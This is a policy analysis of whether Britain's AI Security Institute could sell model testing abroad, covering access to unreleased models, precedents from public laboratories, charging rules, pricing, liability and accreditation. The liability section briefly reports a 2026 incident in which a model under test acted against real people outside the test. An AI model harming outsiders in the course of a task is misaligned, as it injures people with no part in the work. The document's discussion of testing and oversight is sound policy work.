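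The episode lasted about a month. No reported law or formal order kept the models from AISI, though Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing them. The other accounts describe a request. But Anthropic had lost two products to a government directive in June, so it had reason to think carefully before ignoring a request in September.

### Why a foreign client complicates access

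Access granted for public safety may not cover paid work for a foreign client. Under the American order, for example, the government's own testers must accept limits on confidentiality, use and disclosure. If AISI's agreements contain similar limits, a report for a foreign ministry could breach them even if the ministry kept it secret.

Suppose Japan paid AISI for a report on how well an unreleased American model could attack power grids. The developer might object that it had never agreed to this use, or that a leak would help attackers. Washington would also object, because it wanted American systems secured before even AISI saw the models, and the report would give a third government details of the models' abilities. Japan is a close American ally with its own testing institute, so selling to most other customers would be harder to defend.

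The British government would also find the service awkward to defend. Narayan could tell Washington that AISI's tests make both countries safer and are useful to American companies. His case would have been weaker if AISI had also been selling the results.

A contract would have to allow for interruptions in access. If AISI had promised a client a report before every major release, it would have had nothing to deliver on Mythos 5.1, and the September launches would have been in doubt. AISI could offer refunds or promise only its best efforts, but a refund would be little help to a ministry that wants a warning before a model reaches criminals.

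Keeping paid work separate would not fully solve the problem, because testers remember what they learn. A tester who had found a way to break an unreleased model would still know it when a foreign bank asked for a test of a chatbot built on that model. Using the method could betray the developer's confidence, but withholding it would give the bank a worse test than it paid for. AISI could assign different people to the two jobs, but it has few experts.

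### What AISI could sell without privileged access

Open-weight models are the safest basis for a paid service. AISI can download one, remove its safeguards and run it on British computers, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The American framework does not cover these models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an industry adviser who says the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A foreign government could commission a study of how such a model performs in its national language, or of how easily someone could retrain it for fraud.

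Demand for this work may be growing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the June directive made some foreign governments doubt they could depend on the United States. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the directive strengthened existing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI a country relies on. Governments that turn to open-weight models for this reason will want to know what they are adopting. CAISI has examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and found it behind in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. But CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American exports, so these governments might prefer a British evaluation, though Britain is not neutral between the United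 States and China either.

The main limitation of studying open-weight models is that they have trailed the most capable closed models by several months on AISI's cyber tests. A tester can use them to warn a client about abilities that are already spreading, but not to give early warning of what the next closed model will do.

Released closed models are a less secure basis for paid testing. AISI could test them through the public interface and tell a client what ordinary users can get from them. But it usually could not tell whether a model lacked an ability or its safeguards were blocking it, and a developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to break those safeguards. AISI could also lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June. A paid report on a released model would need to state the version and the dates of testing. Private firms with customer accounts could produce a similar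 report.

When testers evaluate a deployed application, the client supplies most of the access. A hospital that buys a test of its triage assistant can give the testers its instructions to the model, its records of past conversations and time with its staff. This internal information is often more useful to the hospital than the model's weights would be. The testers could find that the assistant misses urgent cases under certain conditions, though they might not find out whether the fault lies in the underlying model or in the hospital's software. The supplier could still change or withdraw the model, so the hospital would need a new test after any major update.

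AISI can teach, support testing tools and check other testers' work using open-weight models. If it lost all its privileged access arrangements, it could still offer most kinds of service, but not the one for which foreign governments have the fewest alternatives.

### Private evaluators also need consent

A private evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Where no law requires outside assessment, the developer can choose another firm or none. But a private evaluator's position differs from AISI's in ways that matter for selling abroad.

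A private evaluator can write its access rights into a commercial contract and sue if the developer breaks it, whereas AISI could only complain or ask a minister to lobby. The developer can also agree at the start that certain foreign governments will receive the results. AISI could seek the same terms, but it would then be working partly as the developer's contractor, which is an odd position for a body set up to check developers on the public's behalf.

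Being private gives an evaluator limited protection from the US government. The September request reportedly concerned AISI, and the reports don't mention private evaluators. The June directive was much broader, covering foreign nationals wherever they worked. It shut out a government institute, and it would also have shut out a private firm in London and the foreign staff of a firm in San Francisco. The directive would not have applied to an American evaluator with American staff, but that evaluator would still have lost access to the models when Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

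AISI has some advantages that a company would struggle to match. A minister can argue its case in Washington, as Narayan did, and Parliament may still give the British government the inspection powers that ministers proposed in October. AISI can also work with security agencies on secret material. These advantages help it obtain models for Britain's own protection. They help less with selling its services abroad, because Washington and the developers would also have to accept the foreign customer.

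## Public laboratories that already sell testing, and how they charge

Public bodies in other fields have for decades charged for technical work similar to much of what AISI could sell without privileged access to models. Four are useful comparisons: France's national testing laboratory, LNE, which already tests AI systems; Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA); CAA International, a company owned by Britain's aviation regulator; and the calibration service of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

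The income figures below come from the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2026), the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *2025/26 Annual Report and Accounts*, and a French state inspection by de Mercey and Pillet (2025), *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)*.

| Body | Legal form | Customers | Foreign work | Fees and income | Separation from public duties |
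|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNE | Public body with a commercial purpose, under the industry ministry | About 5,000, mostly companies | Clients abroad, group sites in China and the United States | €47.0 million of commercial revenue in 2024, at prices LNE sets | Separate cost accounts, some certification in subsidiaries |
| VCA | Executive agency of the Department for Transport | Makers of vehicles and parts, government departments | Offices abroad bring in 40% of income | £22.3 million in 2024–25, mostly from fees fixed in law | Slight: the same agency tests and approves |
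| CAA International | Company that the regulator wholly owns | Foreign governments, regulators, aviation organisations | Most of its business | £7.1 million in 2025–26 | Separate company and accounts, shared experts |
| NIST calibrations | Part of a US federal agency | Laboratories and manufacturers | Open by law to governments and firms in friendly countries | Fixed prices or cost | NIST is not a regulator |

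### LNE: an AI laboratory short of paying customers

LNE is the closest precedent because it sells AI tests and also works for INESIA, the French state's own AI institute. The government launched INESIA in January 2025 without giving it a legal identity, and LNE is one of four bodies that coordinate its technical work. LNE is an *établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial*, a French legal form for public bodies that trade. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2024*, LNE does research, measurement, testing, certification and training.

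The French state gave LNE €24 million in 2024 for public tasks such as maintaining national measurement standards. Customers pay for its commercial work. LNE keeps separate cost accounts for the two, so it can check that the subsidy pays only for public work. In 2024 LNE made a surplus of €7.9 million on commercial work and used €1.2 million of it for public work that the grants had not covered. Private competitors usually fear the reverse, that subsidies will support commercial work. But the surplus depends on how LNE divides shared costs such as buildings and electricity, and 2024 was an unusually good year because energy prices had fallen.

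LNE charges more than most of its competitors. It raised prices by 8% on average in 2023 and 4.5% in 2024, and most customers accepted the increases. De Mercey and Pillet note that LNE can raise prices more easily for certification than for testing, where competition is strong. This would put an AI institute at a disadvantage, since it would sell tests and has declined to certify.

LNE's AI laboratory opened a simulation platform in 2023 and a second one in 2024. The second feeds simulated surroundings to a real robot to see how it moves and decides. Farming and food companies can buy tests through agrifoodTEF, a European network with public subsidies. agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments* describes how LNE's experts agree a procedure with the client, test the machine near Paris and send a report. This takes three to 12 months. LNE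 also runs clients' AI on test data remotely, a service described in agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI solutions performance based on testing datasets*. LNE adapts the procedure and the measures to each client in both services, so it is selling AI tests without a settled standard.

Few companies buy LNE's AI services. Its commercial AI work slowed in 2024 when some public contracts ended and nothing replaced them. LNE conceded to the inspectors that the business had not materialised and that most of the demand for its help with AI came from public authorities. The inspectors blamed uncertainty about the EU's AI Act, especially among small firms. They finished their interviews in April 2025, so demand may have grown since. Still, LNE failed to build the business despite having thousands of existing clients, 36 sales staff and a reputation going back to 1901. AISI would start without the clients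 or sales staff.

### VCA: tests that customers must buy

The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) has a much easier product to sell, because a car maker needs the agency's approval to put a new model on the British market. VCA has around 250 staff, according to its *Business Plan 2024 to 2025*, and issued 23,149 approval certificates in 2024–25.

It nevertheless lost £8.8 million that year, with income covering only 72% of its costs. It was replacing old computer systems and hiring for a new British approval scheme. Manufacturers applied to the scheme more slowly than expected, and income came in £3.2 million under budget. If an agency with a legal monopoly on approvals can misjudge demand by that much, an AI institute with voluntary customers could easily do worse.

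Every overseas region of the Vehicle Certification Agency made a surplus, £3.1 million in all on revenue of £8.9 million, while the UK operation lost £11.9 million. But the accounts don't show whether foreign work pays for itself, let alone whether it subsidises British customers. The European office recorded costs of only £0.1 million against revenue of £1.6 million, so staff elsewhere probably did much of the work, and the UK figure presumably includes the cost of headquarters and the new computer systems.

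VCA also had to set up a company in Italy in 2018 to keep testing vehicles for EU approvals after Brexit. Its engineers had the same expertise as before, but EU rules restrict this work to testers with the right legal status. The agency put £1.5 million into the company in 2024–25 and recorded a loss of £384,000 on it.

### CAA International: selling what a regulator knows

CAA International sells advice, training and software for examinations and licensing. It is the best model for AISI's tools and courses, because many of its customers are foreign governments that want to do the work themselves. Practising British regulators design and teach the courses. Half of the company's annual profits go to good causes in aviation.

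This arrangement could lead a British company seeking the regulator's approval to think that buying a course would help. The UK Civil Aviation Authority therefore tells such companies on its *CAA International* page that attendance is not mandatory and that other trainers are available. AISI would need a similar notice if it sold training to developers whose models it tests, and the notice would be more reassuring if different staff did the training and the testing.

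The UK Civil Aviation Authority's company that advises foreign governments is small, although British aviation regulation is well known abroad. In 2025–26 its revenue fell from £8.6 million to £7.1 million, about 3% of the authority's group total, and it made an operating loss of £0.2 million before pension adjustments. It had 51 staff on average. The authority reports the company's results separately from its statutory work, which it funds by charging the industry the full cost. This lets airlines see that their fees are not meant to pay for advice to foreign governments.

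### Which precedents transfer to AI

When a manufacturer sends a measuring instrument to NIST for calibration, NIST reports how far the instrument's readings differ from a reference and how uncertain that comparison is. Another good laboratory should get nearly the same answer. VCA similarly checks cars against written regulations that define a pass. LNE's largest contract, worth €2 million a year, is with the French interior ministry for checking breathalysers, whose readings can also be compared with a correct value.

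AI testers have no reference model with a known level of danger, and mostly no agreed pass mark. They also can't predict how long it will take to find a weakness. Charging for time therefore suits AI testing, while a fixed price per certificate doesn't. Even VCA earns most of its approval income by billing for its engineers' hours and expenses. An AI institute could sell a set number of days of testing on a named version of a model and promise to report whatever it found.

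A foreign ministry that might hire AISI also has no legal obligation to test frontier models. By contrast, VCA's customers are legally required to get approval, and many of CAA International's clients want help to meet international aviation requirements that already bind them. VCA is therefore a weaker precedent for AISI. The best precedents are LNE's separate accounts and tailored tests, and CAA International's sale of training and tools.

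### Permission to charge in Britain

Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for government finance, a British public body normally needs a power in an Act of Parliament to charge for a public service. It also needs the Treasury's consent, even if the Act does not require it. AISI has no founding statute that could give it this power.

AISI may be able to earn some income without specific authority from Parliament. HM Treasury's *DAO 05/26 Service Level Costing* (2026), a letter to the officials who answer to Parliament for public spending, gives the example of a department that needs four floors of a five-storey building. The department may let the fifth floor, but it may not rent a building solely to sublet it without Parliament's authority. By the same reasoning, AISI could probably charge a foreign government for places on a course it already runs for British officials.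 Hiring a dozen testers to work for foreign banks looks more like renting a building to sublet it. AISI would need legal advice on anything in between.

The price depends on the type of service. For ordinary public services, public bodies normally charge the full cost, including overheads, depreciation and the cost of capital. Customers who cost the same to serve should pay the same. For discretionary services in a commercial market, the Treasury expects public bodies to charge a commercial price and earn a return similar to their competitors'. If there are no competitors, they use the government's standard cost of capital as the rate of return. So AISI would have to charge a market price to test a foreign bank's chatbot, but could charge less than a company might for a frontier report that nobody else can write.

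A discount for poor countries would break the rule that similar customers pay the same, and ministers and the Treasury would have to approve it. Paying those countries' full fees from Britain's aid budget would be simpler.

Subsidy and competition law apply too. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits public support that gives an enterprise an economic advantage, and a public body that sells services on a market can count as an enterprise. If AISI used its public computing for commercial work without paying a proper price for it, a private tester that rents its own computing could complain. Competition law restricts what a dominant supplier may do. AISI might be dominant in testing unreleased models, and it would risk breaking that law if it offered those results only to clients who also bought its application tests.

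Other public bodies have struggled to recover their costs even with clear powers. The National Audit Office's *Financial management of fees and charges* (2025) found that services with a target of recovering 100% of their costs recovered 88% on average in 2023–24. Only four of the seven services reviewed met their target. At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2025), the chair said that none had done so consistently between 2019 and 2024.

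Slow decisions are a particular problem for AI testing, because departments took 63 weeks on average to change a fee, and the computing that a thorough test needs could change several-fold in that time. AISI would do better to get approval for a pricing method, such as a day rate plus the actual cost of computing, than for a fixed sum per test. The Treasury must approve any new or amended fee. HM Treasury's *Fees and Charges Template* asks, among other things, how the body forecast its costs and whether the income will replace its existing grant. The grant question would matter a great deal to AISI, because selling tests would not fund any more testing if the Treasury cut its grant by a pound for every pound it earned.

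### Department, agency or company

AISI could sell testing in its current form, with its parent department signing the contracts. This would be quick and cheap, but any dispute with a customer would be with the British government. If AISI became an executive agency like VCA, it would have its own chief executive and published accounts, so Parliament could see whether the service was losing money. It would still legally be part of its department, so disputes would still be with the government.

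A company can sign contracts, buy insurance and face lawsuits in its own name. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested facial recognition for British police, is a government-owned company. HM Treasury accepts that a new body can help show that an assessment is independent or introduce commercial discipline, but it tells departments to be sceptical because new bodies often add to costs. According to its *DAO Letter*, the Treasury also treats the use of company law for this purpose as a question of propriety, and it recently revised its guidance on that question.

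A company would not automatically inherit the model access that makes AISI valuable, so it would need its own agreements with developers. To comply with the subsidy rules, it would also have to pay AISI a proper price for borrowed staff and tools. It might still face government pay limits. LNE earns almost 80% of its income itself, but the French state still controls how fast its average pay can rise, and the inspectors recommended that officials reopen talks with LNE about this.

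A separate company makes most sense for selling training and support, which don't require secret information and resemble what CAA International sells. Reports on unreleased models are the least suitable, because a company would have the weakest claim to the access they require. If AISI charged for those reports, it would have to do so as part of a department.

### How American law differs

CAISI may have clearer authority to charge than AISI because it is part of NIST. Congress has authorised NIST to work for governments and companies in friendly countries, in coordination with the State Department, and requires it to charge for such services unless waiving the fee would better serve the government. NIST can return the payment to the budget that funded the work. Without such a provision, a federal agency must normally hand the money it receives to the US Treasury, so it has little reason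 to sell services. Congress wrote these provisions with measurement and standards in mind, so lawyers would still have to decide whether they cover, for example, a test of an AI agent's hacking ability.

The United States also has federally funded research and development centres, which Britain lacks. A university, non-profit or company runs each centre under a long-term contract with a government agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, to work alongside CAISI. The department would have to show that existing sources do not meet its needs and that it has the expertise to judge the centre's work. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up. A small version of the proposed centre might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

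The main attraction of this form is that a centre outside the civil service could pay more. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. But such a centre would be poorly suited to selling tests, because under federal procurement rules it should not use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private firms.

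### A worked price

This simple example shows how the costs of testing one AI system for a month combine. All the figures are assumptions, not price quotes from AISI or any other laboratory.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people for 20 days each at £900 a day | £108,000 |
| Computing | One round of tests | £60,000 |
| Overhead | 40% of the staff cost | £43,200 |
| Cost of one job | | £211,200 |

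The service also has fixed costs of £2 million a year, for things such as a secure laboratory, contract lawyers and keeping the tests up to date. If the institute charges £300,000 a job, each job contributes £88,800 towards those costs. The service therefore needs 23 jobs a year to cover them, which leaves a surplus of £42,400.

If only 12 customers come, about half that number, the service loses £934,400. Its income then covers 79% of its costs, which is below the British average but above VCA's figure. To break even on 12 jobs, it would have to charge about £377,900 each, or 26% more, and the higher price might drive away some of those customers.

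That calculation assumes that testers without a client go back to public work. If AISI had hired people for 23 jobs and had no other work for them, it would still pay £151,200 in staff costs and overhead for each of the 11 missing jobs, and the loss would grow to about £2.6 million. AISI could probably avoid most of that extra loss because it has plenty of public work for idle testers, but a new company with no other work could not.

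Small errors in the cost estimate matter even more than weak demand. If the computing cost doubled to £120,000, each job would leave only £28,800 and the service would need 70 customers a year. Tests of AI agents can easily need more computing than planned, especially when a client asks the testers to try harder to make the system fail. This is another reason to bill for computing separately.

The assumed costs may also be too low. AISI's budget of up to £660,000 per technical employee is £3,300 a day over 200 working days, so the job's 120 staff days would cost up to £396,000. The actual cost may be lower, but a £300,000 fee might still not recover it in full. Even on the original assumptions, the fee barely exceeds the average cost at 23 jobs, so it would not earn a commercial return. Adding 10% to that cost would bring the price to about £328,000.

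Twenty-three jobs would also take 2,760 staff days, or about 14 people working full time. AISI would receive £6.9 million for lending about one in seven of its technical staff to paying customers, and would keep almost none of it as surplus.

### Who is liable for a wrong result

Testers might miss a weakness that later lets criminals into a client's system, or report a danger that doesn't exist and cost the developer sales. The tester's liability to its client depends mostly on their contract. In England, a business that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, and the law treats a government department's activities as business for this purpose. A client who sued over a missed weakness would have to show that a competent tester would have found it, which is hard in a field with few agreed methods.

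The institute would want to cap its liability, perhaps at a small multiple of the fee. Under English law, a supplier cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a cap on other losses usually has to be reasonable. A report should therefore state which version the testers examined, what they tried, how long they spent and what the client may use the result for.

People outside the contract have a weaker claim. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the published accounts to buy shares. A claim by a bank that read AISI's results online would probably fail for similar reasons. The bank would have a stronger claim if AISI had sent it the report knowing that the bank would rely on the findings for a particular decision.

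Certifiers carry more risk, because people rely on certificates without reading the evidence behind them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent towards women who had received the implants. AISI refuses to call models safe, which gives it some protection against such claims. It would lose that protection if it began to sell certificates.

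A public laboratory needs to be able to settle disputes and to keep records for them, as LNE's experience shows. A French decree of 2024 gave LNE the power to settle with a customer or supplier. De Mercey and Pillet report that police have also consulted its records after manufacturers complained about defective products. An AI tester would need to keep its prompts, the model's outputs, the settings and the exact version for years, with the developer's permission. VCA's accounts list no contingent liabilities (possible future claims), which means it knew of no significant claim against it, though its work may still carry risk.

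### Who is liable for harm during a test

Harm during a test raises different questions because the victim may have no connection with either party. In the incident that AISI reported in August 2026, an AI model acted against real people outside the test. If such an attack had damaged somebody's business, AISI would have been the most obvious party for the owner to sue, because it ran the model and chose its safeguards. Since 1947 people have been able to sue the British government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. The developer might share the blame if it had hidden a known danger from the testers. A court would also have to decide whether the testers should have foreseen what the model did, with little case law on AI agents to guide it.

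A client hospital can permit an attack on its own software, but not on the cloud company that hosts it or on another hospital connected to the same network. Unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, so before testing starts, the institute should get written permission from everyone whose systems the test could reach. It should also run the tested system in isolation where it can.

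A separate company would protect public money from claims, though not always completely. VCA's Italian subsidiary is a separate company, but VCA accepts that in practice it must cover the subsidiary's losses. A government would also find it politically difficult to let an AI testing company it owned go bankrupt after the company had injured people abroad.

American law protects the government more. Federal law rules out most claims against the United States for misrepresentation, for injuries suffered abroad and for officials' policy judgments. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court relied on the exception for policy judgments to reject claims over a fatal fire on an aircraft that federal regulators had certified. A foreign buyer might therefore get better legal protection from an insured private tester than from CAISI.

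The British government generally bears its own risks instead of buying insurance, but the institute's price should still cover the cost of those risks. If we also assume that one job in 200 leads to a £5 million claim, the institute should add £25,000 to the cost of every job. At a fee of £300,000, it would then need 32 customers a year to break even instead of 23.

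## How accreditation makes a test result trusted abroad

Suppose AISI sold a ministry in Ghana a report that an open-weight model had completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The ministry could not easily repeat the test and would know AISI only by reputation. Importers who rely on foreign laboratories to test toys or steel have the same problem, and they usually look for accreditation. Accreditation means that somebody they have reason to trust has already assessed the laboratory, so they don't have to assess it themselves.

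### From the standard to the buyer

The system has five steps:

1. A standards body publishes requirements. The two main international bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish many of theirs jointly, which is why the names begin with "ISO/IEC".
2. A laboratory tests an item by a stated method and reports the result.
3. A certifier may compare the result with a standard and issue a certificate. Many tests stop at step 2.
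4. A national accreditor, such as UKAS, examines the laboratory or certifier and accredits it for named activities.
5. Accreditors from other countries examine that accreditor, and agree to treat its accreditations as equal to their own.

The ministry would then need to trust only the international arrangement in step 5. But nobody in steps 4 and 5 repeats the hacking test. Assessors look at a sample of a laboratory's work, so they can easily miss a mistake in one report.

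The last step changed this year. Since 2000, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) had each run an international arrangement, ILAC's mainly for laboratories and IAF's mainly for certifiers. The two organisations voted in 2019 to form a single body, according to *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, by the American accreditor ANAB. The new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), announced that it had started full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement. This arrangement will cover everything the earlier two did, according to *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), by the Australian accreditor NATA. Accreditations issued under the old arrangements still count.

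*Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (UKAS, 2026) gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Even so, BSI, the British certifier, has been accredited for the same AI standard by three accreditors, in Britain, the Netherlands and North America, and advertises that it was the first to do so (BSI, 2026). The other two accreditations would have been much less useful to BSI if every customer accepted one from UKAS as equal to a local one. The arrangement also binds only accreditors, not governments, so a foreign regulator can still insist on a test by a laboratory it chooses.

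### What each standard covers

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What they produce | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A test result | A named model's score on a fixed set of hacking tasks |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A judgement on whether an item meets requirements | A check of a hospital's triage assistant after installation |
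| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A product certificate | A certificate that a chatbot meets a security standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop or use AI | A system for managing AI | A developer's procedures for assessing risk |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 | Schellman's certificate for Anthropic |
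| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | An accreditation | UKAS accrediting a testing laboratory |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard that best fits AISI's work. To be accredited under it, a laboratory has to show that it has competent staff, suitable equipment and sound methods, and that it handles test items and writes reports properly. NIST's *Accreditation* describes the American agency's own accreditation programme. The laboratory applies and pays a fee, assessors visit, and the laboratory corrects any problems they find. It also takes part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same thing and compare results. Accreditation is "solely a finding of laboratory competence" and does not guarantee any particular result.

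Some of AISI's work would fit this standard badly, because two experts who each spend two weeks probing the same model by hand may well find different weaknesses. Inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 leaves more room for professional judgement, but inspectors have to judge an item against requirements, and hardly any requirements exist for frontier models.

Even if AISI changed its mind about certifying models, ISO/IEC 17065 would present a further difficulty, because it bars a certifier from consulting on the products it certifies. AISI tells developers how it broke their safeguards so that they can fix them, which is useful public work but looks a lot like consultancy.

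### What an AI management certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of these standards written for organisations that build or use AI, and it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. A company with a simple spam filter and a company with a frontier model can both be certified, and a reader could not tell from their certificates which product was more dangerous.

Schellman certified Anthropic after auditing the company's management, and Mythos 5 came out much later. The certificate therefore does not conflict with what the model did in the cyber test that AISI reported in August. Certificates of this kind normally run for three years, with shorter checks each year, and a leading developer releases many models in that time.

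ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the auditors, came out in 2025, after Schellman issued that certificate. AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* explains that the standard adds AI-specific requirements on competence, impartiality and audit length. These should improve audits of management, but the audits still do not test models.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are spreading anyway, and buyers abroad will see them more often than test reports. Seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, sought accreditation for the standard in the first group of a UKAS pilot, and UKAS (2025) counted 12 more in a second group. The pilot has ended, and UKAS now takes applications through its normal process, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) allows BSI to issue accredited certificates in any country, so Britain can already export this part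 of AI assurance through a private company.

### Who could accredit a state institute

UKAS could accredit AISI. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory can be a defined part of a larger legal body, so AISI's position inside a government department would not rule it out. The type of work would not rule it out either, since UKAS has accredited a London laboratory of KPMG, the accounting firm, for information technology testing (UKAS, *Schedule of Accreditation*, 2025).

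UKAS has the advantage of independence. It is a non-profit company outside government and the only national accreditor that the British government recognises. The European regulation on accreditation, which Britain kept in its own law when it left the EU, requires a national accreditor to be independent of the bodies it assesses and of commercial pressure. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, adds that the people who decide on an accreditation must not have carried out the assessment.

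UKAS would struggle more to find people who could judge AISI's work. It relies on outside technical experts, and has asked for more of them in AI. Most people who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities work for AISI, another government institute, a developer or a private tester. Developers have an interest in how strict AISI is, and private testers would be competing with AISI if it sold tests. Staff from another institute in the international network are probably the best choice, though the network is small and its members depend on one another's goodwill.

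In the United States, NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which accredits private, government and foreign laboratories. NVLAP could in principle accredit CAISI, but CAISI is also part of NIST, so a foreign buyer would see one part of an agency approving another. CAISI's impartiality would also be in question, because its focus areas include protecting American AI from adversaries and shaping the international environment in favour of the adoption of American AI, according to a NIST presentation (2026). The United States, unlike Britain, has several accreditors, so CAISI could avoid the first problem by going to a private one such as ANAB, but doubts about its impartiality would remain.

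CAISI might also go without accreditation, as NIST's calibration laboratories do. NIST's quality manager told customers that the agency "does not employ third-party audits" of its measurement services and assesses itself against ISO/IEC 17025 and similar standards (Bruce, 2026). Customers accept this because NIST maintains the national standards that other American laboratories measure against, and because other countries' measurement institutes regularly compare results with it. The letter does not concern CAISI, whose customers would have less reason to accept self-assessment because AI testers have no such shared reference.

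### Writing the tests, selling them and approving competitors

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI write the requirements for firms that test AI in power stations. If AISI also sold such tests, it could write the requirements around methods it already used. UKAS would accredit the firms but would need AISI's experts to help assess them, so AISI's staff would see competitors' procedures. A firm that failed would suspect that AISI wanted its customers, and would have no way of knowing if AISI had in fact acted fairly.

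NVLAP has had a milder version of this problem for years. It often uses NIST staff as assessors, and another NIST office trains state laboratories that NVLAP then accredits. NVLAP (2011) explains how it keeps training and accreditation separate. The office's staff take no part in assessing the laboratories, and NVLAP's staff give the laboratories no help. Assessors declare their past and expected dealings with any laboratory they assess. Only NVLAP's own staff make the final decision, and the managers above them in NIST take no part in it.

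These are sensible rules, and AISI and UKAS could copy them. But they come from NVLAP's description of itself, and they cover a government office that helps laboratories, not one that competes with them for paying customers. NIST has also expanded its own role in AI testing. In July it launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). If NVLAP began to accredit private AI testers, some of them would be doing work that NIST also does.

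One remedy is to have a separate board write the requirements, as David Manheim and colleagues proposed in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They argued that publishing audit standards is not enough, and can do harm if inconsistent standards multiply and nobody follows them. A permanent board would keep revising the methods as AI changes. Financial auditing offers a precedent. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created a board to write standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and punish bad audits, but not to audit the companies itself.

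The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would be less independent of the firms it accredits, because it would be embarrassed if a firm it had both accredited and funded proved incompetent.

A board would have some conflicts of interest, because in a field this small its qualified members would mostly come from AISI, the developers and the firms that have to follow its standards. It would also be powerless unless buyers or regulators insisted on those standards. Still, it would let AISI contribute what it knows without making the final decisions about its competitors. If Britain had no such board, AISI would do better to write the requirements or sell the tests, but not both. Writing the requirements seems more valuable, since many firms can run a test once somebody has worked out what a good one looks like.

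### How governments came to accept each other's security certificates

Governments already have a system for accepting one another's tests of software security. In the 1980s and early 1990s, North American and European governments used different criteria to judge whether a product was secure, so a company that sold to several of them might have to pay for several evaluations. The governments merged their criteria into one set, the Common Criteria, and in 1998 five governments, including Britain's, agreed to recognise certificates based on it. A wider arrangement followed in 2000, and the current one, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, dates from 2014.

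A company that wants a certificate hires an approved laboratory to evaluate its product. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, and the other members accept it. In the United States, the national body is part of the Defense Department, and laboratories have obtained their accreditation from NVLAP. An archived copy of NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP)* lists Common Criteria testing among NVLAP's programmes. AI testing could divide the work in the same way, with private laboratories running the tests, an accreditor checking the laboratories, and a government body that does not sell tests making the final decision.

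Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 countries, half of which issue certificates while the rest only accept those issued elsewhere. The countries that only accept certificates include Bangladesh, Ethiopia and, despite its founding role, the United Kingdom. New Zealand gave up its right to issue certificates in 2021 so that its status matched the effort it was putting in, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Running a national scheme takes work even for a rich country with a close partner, as New Zealand had in Australia.

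The members limited which certificates they would accept. The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance, and higher levels require more demanding evaluations. The 2000 arrangement covered the first four levels. The current one generally covers only the first two, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by the German cybersecurity agency BSI (unrelated to the British certifier). Members also accept certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a shared set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. Members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, and deep evaluations depend more on the individual evaluator. A smaller group of European countries accepted one another's certificates at higher levels. Members can also refuse a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

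An arrangement for AI would probably start the same way. Governments might accept one another's automated tests of a named model, which are the quickest and least thorough tests AISI runs. They would be slower to accept the results of weeks of expert probing, which depend heavily on who did it, and slowest to rely on a foreign report about threats to national security. This would be a disadvantage for AISI, which has the most to offer in the last two areas.

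The Common Criteria are also a discouraging precedent for selling tests to governments. The company that makes the product pays for the evaluation, and governments such as Bangladesh's or Ethiopia's can use the certificate for free. If AI testing were funded the same way, developers would be the paying customers.

Slow approval would also be a problem. The UK government's roadmap cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't seek it because of the cost. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months on AISI's cyber tests, so a certificate that took a year would arrive after anyone could download a model with much the same abilities.

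### The British roadmap

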